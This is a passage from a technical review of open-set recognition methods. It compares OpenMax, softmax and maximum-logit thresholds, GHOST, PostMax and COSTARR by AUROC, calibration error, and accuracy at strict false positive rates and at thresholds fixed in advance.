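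Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggest that their combined accuracy, the average of the first two columns, makes softmax look better than it is because a higher threshold can always increase the share of unknown scenes rejected. That cannot explain this gap, since the two methods have almost equal accuracy on known scenes. The ROC curves may cross, with OpenMax better at other thresholds. OpenMax may also have assigned some known scenes to the wrong known class, which would lower its accuracy in the first column but not its AUROC.

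Kwiatkowska and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network trained on examples of unknown scenes as an eleventh class. OpenMax then rejected 74.8% of unknown scenes but classified only 38.9% of known ones correctly. The 0.7 threshold rejected 66.4% of unknown scenes and classified 48.8% of known ones correctly, a slightly better average. They conclude that thresholds are a simpler and still effective choice because OpenMax adds little for the effort of implementing it.

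A difference of 2.4 points in AUROC is inconclusive when it comes from one dataset and one network of 70,000 parameters, without repeated runs. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues criticise recent evaluations for relying on small-scale data, and this comparison has the same weakness. The autoencoder's 14-point lead is much more convincing. The recordings contained a strong signal about unknown scenes that both OpenMax and softmax missed.

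### Are the probabilities better calibrated?

OpenMax produces a probability for "unknown", which a plain softmax lacks. If that probability were accurate, OpenMax could be useful even if it ranked images no better than softmax. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) tested this in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* by comparing OpenMax with a softmax threshold on three types of network. They used six known and four unknown classes from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

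Their main measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions by confidence and average the gaps between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. An error of 0.30 means confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. They measured it before and after temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out images of the known classes.

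| Dataset and network | Softmax, before | OpenMax, before | Softmax, after | OpenMax, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.230 | 0.197 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.269 | 0.268 |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.275 | 0.151 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.218 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.209 |
| SVHN, EfficientNet | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.193 |

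When every class was known, the same kinds of network had calibration errors of at most 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN after temperature scaling. Unknown classes therefore make the calibration of both methods much worse. Before scaling, OpenMax is better in two rows and slightly worse in four. After scaling, it has a lower average error, 0.206 against 0.226, but the EfficientNet result on CIFAR-10 accounts for all of that difference.

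The second measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. OpenMax did worse than the softmax threshold in all 12 comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.11. If the experiments followed the printed formula, which sums the errors over only the six known classes, OpenMax did worse despite having an advantage on unknown images. Softmax must distribute a total probability of 1 over those classes, so its error on an unknown image is at least 1/6, whereas OpenMax can move nearly all the probability to "unknown" and bring its error close to 0.

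OpenMax improved accuracy, for instance from 79.3% to 81.1% with the ResNet on SVHN. Lyu and colleagues conclude that OpenMax makes decisions somewhat more accurate without making the probabilities clearly more reliable.

A better Weibull fit could not fully solve this, because the correct probability of "unknown" depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose OpenMax assigns a 0.5 probability of "unknown" to 100 known and 100 unknown images, which is correct for that mix. If unknown images become a tenth as common, the same output covers 100 known and 10 unknown images, and the correct probability falls to 9%. The fitted curve stays the same because the tail of the training distances has not changed. Reading the output as a probability therefore requires estimating the share of unknown inputs separately and adjusting for it.

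## Whether the metric and the operating threshold decide the result

OpenMax never clearly beat the maximum logit in OpenOOD. However, that benchmark ranks methods by AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a working system uses only one. Bisgin and colleagues also counted how many known images each method accepts and labels correctly at fixed false positive rates. Their results are the strongest evidence that simple thresholds are not enough.

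### OpenMax at strict thresholds

In protocol 1, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes are not animals. The table gives test results in percent for two of the three networks. Within each block, all four scores come from the same network. The last three columns show the correct classification rate at the given false positive rate.

| Training | Score | AUROC | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
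| Softmax | MSP | 88.1 | 7.7 | 31.9 | 55.0 |
| Softmax | MLS | 96.9 | 14.2 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Softmax | OpenMax | 92.0 | 27.9 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Softmax | Extreme value machine | 91.6 | 4.1 | 30.7 | 58.9 |
| Entropic | MSP | 96.6 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 66.7 |
| Entropic | MLS | 97.9 | 21.1 | 49.6 | 67.3 |
| Entropic | OpenMax | 95.4 | 36.2 | 58.6 | 67.2 |
| Entropic | Extreme value machine | 91.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 60.4 |

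With softmax training, the maximum logit beats OpenMax by 4.9 points of AUROC, but OpenMax does better when few unknown images may be accepted. At a false positive rate (the share of unknown images accepted) of 0.1%, OpenMax correctly classifies almost twice as many known images, and at 1% it leads by 5 points. At 10%, the maximum logit leads by 4 points. With entropic training, OpenMax's lead at 1% grows to 9 points, and it no longer trails at 10%.

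This barely shows in the AUROC, which gives equal weight to equal stretches of the false positive axis. False positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that axis, so a lead of 10 points throughout that range adds only 0.1 points to the AUROC, and a method can easily lose more than that at higher rates.

OpenMax loses AUROC on known images that lie far from their class mean. In the softmax network, it labels 69.0% of the known images correctly when nothing is rejected, but it keeps only 61.6% at a false positive rate of 10%. The maximum logit falls much less, from 67.8% to 65.6%. Bisgin and colleagues plotted the scores and found that OpenMax sharply lowers the confidence of most unknown images, but also of many known ones. These known images then rank below a large share of the unknown images, which lowers AUROC but makes no difference at a strict threshold that would reject them anyway.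 The result at a strict threshold depends on the few unknown images with the highest scores. An unknown object with a very large logit severely worsens the maximum logit's result at a false positive rate of 0.1%, whereas OpenMax can lower that object's score because it is far from the class mean.

A Weibull fit does not bring this advantage by itself, because the extreme value machine also uses one and lacks the advantage. Its AUROC in the softmax network is within half a point of OpenMax's, but at 0.1% it gets only 4.1% of the known images right, while OpenMax gets 27.9%. The extreme value machine scores a new image using the gaps between known classes, and its settings come from a search on the negative classes, which in this protocol are other animals. Bisgin and colleagues suspect that such settings work poorly on different unknowns. OpenMax compares an image only with its own class,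 so it depends less on what the other classes look like.

### How firm these gaps are

Each row of results comes from a single trained network, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence. Results at the strictest operating point, a false positive rate of 0.1%, also depend on the choice of test images. If the test set contains all 50 ImageNet validation images for each of the 166 unknown classes, it has 8,300 unknown images, and about eight of them are accepted as known at that rate. In another sample of the same size, five or eleven could easily score above the same threshold. Based on how steeply the curves rise between 0.1% and 1%, this variation alone would typically move a result at 0.1% by 4 to 6 points.

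OpenMax's lead of 13.7 points is larger than that. OpenMax also leads in the other two networks, by 15.2 points after entropic training and by 28.8 points in the network with a garbage class, where the maximum logit gets only 2.3% right. The three networks are not repeats of one experiment, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the lead is an accident of one training run.

In repeated trials on small images, the correct classification rate at 1% and 0.1% was much less stable than the AUROC. van den Bergh and colleagues ran the CIFAR+10 benchmark on five different splits of the classes. For OpenMax on ordinarily trained networks, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for AUROC, 3.0 for the correct classification rate at 1% and 12.3 at 0.1%. The maximum logit had the higher average on all three, by 2.1, 4.7 and 2.4 points, but the 2.4-point difference at 0.1% is far too small to trust.

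### Similar unknown classes and tied scores

In protocol 3, known and unknown classes come from the same mixture of animals, plants and objects, and OpenMax's advantage disappears. A dash means no threshold reaches the false positive rate.

| Training | Score | AUROC | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MSP | 80.1 | – | – | 54.0 |
| Softmax | MLS | 83.6 | 8.4 | 21.1 | 51.9 |
| Softmax | OpenMax | 81.0 | – | – | 54.6 |
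| Softmax | Extreme value machine | 81.5 | – | 18.2 | 52.4 |
| Entropic | MSP | 83.4 | – | 29.4 | 56.8 |
| Entropic | MLS | 83.4 | 10.2 | 25.5 | 55.8 |
| Entropic | OpenMax | 81.5 | – | 29.1 | 57.4 |
| Entropic | Extreme value machine | 82.8 | – | – | 54.8 |

OpenMax's correct classification rate is within a point of the MSP's wherever both have one. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested offers a reasonable improvement over the MSP when the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

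Results are mixed in Protocol 2, which tests hunting dogs against other four-legged animals. On the softmax network, OpenMax beats the maximum logit at 0.1% (8.3% to 4.3%) but loses at 1% (17.3% to 28.0%). The extreme value machine has its only success in this protocol, where it reaches 11.3% at 0.1% on the network with a garbage class, the best result at that level.

The dashes come from tied scores. The top softmax probability can be written as 1/(1 + S), where

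S = Σ exp(z_j − z_top), summed over all classes except the top one.

In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, 1 + S rounds to 1 once S is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This happens when the top logit exceeds the others by roughly 17 to 22, depending on the number of competing classes. All images beyond that point score exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them.

This flaw comes more from the arithmetic than from the method. Ranking images by −log S gives the same order as the MSP and separates the images that rounding merges. The same calculation works for OpenMax if the sum uses its revised logits and includes the logit for "unknown". The maximum logit therefore appears to win at 0.1% in protocol 3 only because the entries it is compared with are blank. Where the MSP can reach a strict operating point, it may well do better than the maximum logit. In a rerun of this protocol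 by van den Bergh and colleagues, the MSP could reach 1% with the ordinarily trained network, and it classified 21.4% of the known images correctly there, against 14.6% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit still had the higher AUROC, 87.7 to 86.4, so the choice between these two simple scores also depends on the metric.

### The same protocols with better networks

Vaze and colleagues would predict that better training helps the simple scores catch up. The rerun tests this with the same protocols and ResNet-50 architecture, but with a different optimiser, a gradually falling learning rate and early stopping. Accuracy on the known classes of protocol 1 rose from 67.8% to 77.4% with ordinary training.

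van den Bergh and colleagues also included GHOST, which fits a normal distribution to each feature of each class. It adds up how many standard deviations the image's features lie from the mean of the predicted class, and divides the top logit by that total. As *GHOST* points out, the resulting score falls with distance from the class mean, as open-set theory requires, and a threshold applies to it directly. The method involves no extreme value fit. Outlier Exposure, in the lower half of the table, is nearly the same as entropic training.

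| Training | Score | AUROC | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 95.3 | 22.7 | 53.4 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary | MLS | 98.5 | 31.3 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary | OpenMax | 98.7 | 34.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary | GHOST | 99.1 | 44.9 | 71.4 | 77.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | MSP | 98.2 | 27.9 | 62.7 | 77.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | MLS | 99.0 | 36.7 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | OpenMax | 98.2 | 28.2 | 62.4 | 77.4 |
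| Outlier Exposure | GHOST | 99.1 | 48.0 | 74.4 | 77.8 |

With ordinary training, OpenMax's lead over the maximum logit shrinks from 13.7 to 3.1 points at 0.1% and from 5.1 to 0.9 points at 1%, because the newer network improves the maximum logit's results far more than OpenMax's. OpenMax's AUROC deficit also disappears, so the large disagreement between the metrics was partly due to the older network.

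GHOST beats OpenMax at both strict rates in this network and in the four others trained for the protocol. So comparing an image with the spread of its own class helps at strict thresholds, but doesn't require a Weibull tail. GHOST does have a weakness on small images. On CIFAR+10 with ordinary training, its AUROC is 95.1 against OpenMax's 94.5, but at a false positive rate of 1% it classifies 28.1% of the known images correctly, against 67.8% for OpenMax. Choosing between them by AUROC there would mean picking the worse system for strict use.

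After Outlier Exposure, OpenMax trails the maximum logit by 8.5 points at a false positive rate of 0.1% and by 10.7 at 1%, whereas Bisgin and colleagues found it well ahead after entropic training. Tuning probably explains much of this reversal. Bisgin and colleagues chose settings by the sum of correct classification rates at four false positive rates, three of them at or below 10%, and selected a tail of 500. van den Bergh and colleagues used the area under the OSCR curve, to which the lowest false positive rates contribute almost nothing, and selected a tail of 10. With this short tail and training distances multiplied by 1.7, the Weibull curves affect only the most distant images. OpenMax then behaves like the MSP, and their rows in the table agree to within half a point. The metric used for tuning can therefore decide the result through the choice of settings. Tuning OpenMax on one network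 by both criteria would show how much of the reversal they cause.

### What a false acceptance costs

Researchers disagree on which part of the curve matters. Bisgin and colleagues hold that most applications need very few false positives, but Cruz and colleagues hold that most are not security-sensitive and don't need very low false positive rates. Manuel Günther is an author of both papers, so the two views do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

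The answer depends on costs. Suppose that known and unknown images are equally common, and that accepting an unknown image costs c times as much as failing to classify a known one. The average loss, up to a constant factor, is

loss = (1 − correct classification rate) + c × false positive rate

Rejecting everything gives a loss of 1. The table shows this loss for Bisgin and colleagues' softmax network on protocol 1, with each method at the best of its three published operating points.

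| c | MSP | MLS | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

When both errors count equally, the maximum logit does slightly better than OpenMax. OpenMax does better once a false acceptance counts ten times as much (c = 10), and at c = 100 the MSP is no better than rejecting everything. The factor c also includes the ratio of unknown to known images, so having ten unknown images for every known one has the same effect as giving false acceptances ten times the weight. With the better network in the 2026 rerun, OpenMax's advantage at c = 10 drops from 0.05 to 0.01.

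### A threshold fixed in advance

All these figures share an idealisation, because finding the threshold for a false positive rate of exactly 1% takes the unknown test images themselves. Cruz and colleagues propose to fix the threshold beforehand. They define open-set accuracy as

OSA(θ) = ρ × CCR(θ) + (1 − ρ) × (1 − FPR(θ))

where CCR is the correct classification rate, FPR the false positive rate and ρ the share of known images in the set. They pick the θ that maximises this on validation images of known classes and a surrogate set of unknown ones, and then apply it unchanged to test images with other unknowns. The result is the operational open-set accuracy.

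Their new method, PostMax, divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to these values for all correctly classified training images and uses the distribution's cumulative probability as the score. They compared PostMax with simple scores and two leading out-of-distribution detectors. NNGuide adjusts the network's confidence using stored training features, and SCALE rescales features inside the network. All methods ran on the same pretrained ImageNet networks. The table shows operational open-set accuracy for Hiera-H, a large transformer. The last column shows the score of a system that rejects everything, calculated from the test set sizes.

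| Unknown images | PostMax | MSP | MLS | NNGuide | SCALE | Reject all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.727 | 0.50 |
| NINCO | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.707 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.37 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.64 |
| Places | 0.785 | 0.754 | 0.691 | 0.745 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| SUN | 0.795 | 0.758 | 0.709 | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.50 |
| Textures | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.660 | 0.715 | 0.34 |
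| Easy unknowns of Vaze and colleagues | 0.818 | 0.740 | 0.662 | 0.744 | 0.568 | 0.83 |

PostMax is best on every set. It is also best on every set with ConvNeXtV2-H, a convolutional network, where it beats the nearest competitor by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The MSP beats the maximum logit throughout the table. The paper's statistical tests compare five samples of known test images rather than five trained networks, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

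An advantage in AUROC can nearly disappear or even reverse when methods are compared by accuracy at a chosen threshold. On NINCO, PostMax has an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.83 for the MSP, but its operational accuracy is only 0.001 higher. When the hard unknowns of Vaze and colleagues are the test set and the easy ones are the surrogates, PostMax has a higher AUROC than the MSP (0.77 against 0.73) but a lower operational accuracy (0.634 against 0.673).

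Neither system is usable in that last test, since rejecting everything would score 0.83. They do this badly because Cruz and colleagues chose the threshold on equal numbers of known and unknown images, then tested it on five unknown images for every known one. In the last row of the table, the ratio of unknown to known images also shifts from about 1:1 to 5:1, and PostMax scores just below a system that rejects everything. Operational accuracy therefore depends on both how good the score is and how accurately the mix was guessed, and values for different sets of unknowns are not comparable.

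The choice of surrogates can matter even more. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the iNaturalist images with thresholds from two surrogate sets.

| | AUROC | Threshold from hard ImageNet unknowns | Threshold from OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostMax | 0.882 | 0.571 | 0.762 |
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.702 | 0.745 |
| MLS | 0.804 | 0.669 | 0.705 |

PostMax moves from last place to first between the last two columns, which differ only in their surrogates. Its last-place score of 0.571 is close to the 0.5 that rejecting everything would score, so the threshold was probably much too strict. The hard surrogates reportedly include many images of known classes, and a threshold search that tries to reject those will also reject real known images. The hard surrogates hurt the two simple scores much less.

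Training on negative images can bias the threshold in the opposite direction. In protocol 2 of the 2026 rerun, adding an output for the negative classes raised the MSP's AUROC from 80.1 to 84.5 but lowered its operational accuracy from 76.4% to 65.2%. The threshold was set on validation images of the same negative classes, which the network had learned to recognise, so it was probably too lenient for new ones. OpenMax did much better on this network, at 78.8%, but so did the maximum logit, which is taken before softmax, at 79.7%.

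### What the Pareto fit adds to PostMax

PostMax, which Terrance Boult co-authored, belongs to the same family of ideas as OpenMax. Cruz and colleagues write that difficulties in choosing parameters limited the earlier Weibull methods, and they count it as an advantage that PostMax has no tail size to select. They leave OpenMax out of their comparison as "much worse", without giving figures. The 2026 rerun does not support that strong a claim for dissimilar unknowns. With its ordinarily trained network on protocol 1, OpenMax scores slightly higher than PostMax, with an AUROC of 98.7 against 98.0 and a correct classification rate of 34.4% against 33.0% at 0.1%. PostMax is clearly better on protocol 2, with an AUROC of 88.2 against 83.4.

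The Pareto distribution cannot be the source of PostMax's gains. Its cumulative probability is

Ψ(ℓ) = 1 − (1 + ξ(ℓ − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where ℓ is the normalised logit and μ, σ and ξ are the location, scale and shape. PostMax uses one such curve for all classes, so it cannot even rescale one class against another, as OpenMax's separate curves can. Since the curve rises with ℓ, it keeps the ranking and with it the AUROC and the OSCR curve, apart from possible ties at its ends.

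The fit also does not help to transfer a threshold in these experiments. A threshold on Ψ(ℓ) accepts the same images as the matching threshold on ℓ, so operational accuracy is the same with or without the fit. PostMax's performance collapses under the hard surrogates, which shows that the mapping does not protect against a badly chosen threshold.

The fit could help someone who has no surrogates and wants to set the threshold as a probability, or to use one probability for several networks. Ψ(ℓ) is at best the share of correctly classified training images with a lower score, not the probability that an image belongs to a known class, although *SmoothOperator* describes it as a calibrated probability. With over a million training images, counting gives that share directly and almost without error. The Pareto curve may also fit worst near the rejection threshold, which lies among the lowest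 scores of correctly classified images. PostMax fits the curve to all of these images, but the theory behind it covers only values above a high limit. For any shape ξ above −1, the curve's density is highest at the bottom of its range, where one would expect images of known classes to be rare.

The fit does not change the ranking, so comparing PostMax with the maximum logit isolates the effect of dividing by feature length. On Hiera-H, the division raises AUROC by 7 to 15 points. Cruz and colleagues illustrate why with one class in another transformer. Images of that class had a mean feature length of 3.48, while unknown images that the network assigned to it had mean lengths between 5.26 and 5.92. The long vectors produced large logits. Dividing the logits by length separated the groups, with a mean of 2.64 for the known images and 1.49 to 1.84 for the unknown ones.

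The gain from dividing the maximum logit by feature length depends on the network. The undivided maximum logit benefits when unknown images have shorter features than known ones, as they did in the ordinarily trained networks of van den Bergh and colleagues. On the three ImageNet protocols, division changed the AUROC of the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 by between −0.5 and +1.0 points. On CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it lowered the AUROC by about 2 points. Division did worse in protocol 3 when the network was trained with Outlier Exposure. The negative images there resemble the known classes, and training pulled the features of both the negative images and similar known images towards zero. At a false positive rate of 1%, PostMax then classified 12.7% of the known images correctly, compared with 17.7% for the maximum logit and 21.8% for the MSP.

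Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a score should compare an image with its predicted class, not rely on length alone. Their method, COSTARR, multiplies the normalised top logit by a cosine similarity to the class mean. It computes the similarity on the features before and after multiplying them by the class's weights. With the OpenImage-O surrogates, COSTARR had a higher operational accuracy than PostMax, the MSP and the maximum logit in all 20 combinations of five networks and four sets of unknowns. Its margin over PostMax ranged from 0.1 to 7 points. COSTARR keeps the class mean from OpenMax but fits no extreme value distribution. The comparison did not include OpenMax, so its deficit against COSTARR remains unmeasured.
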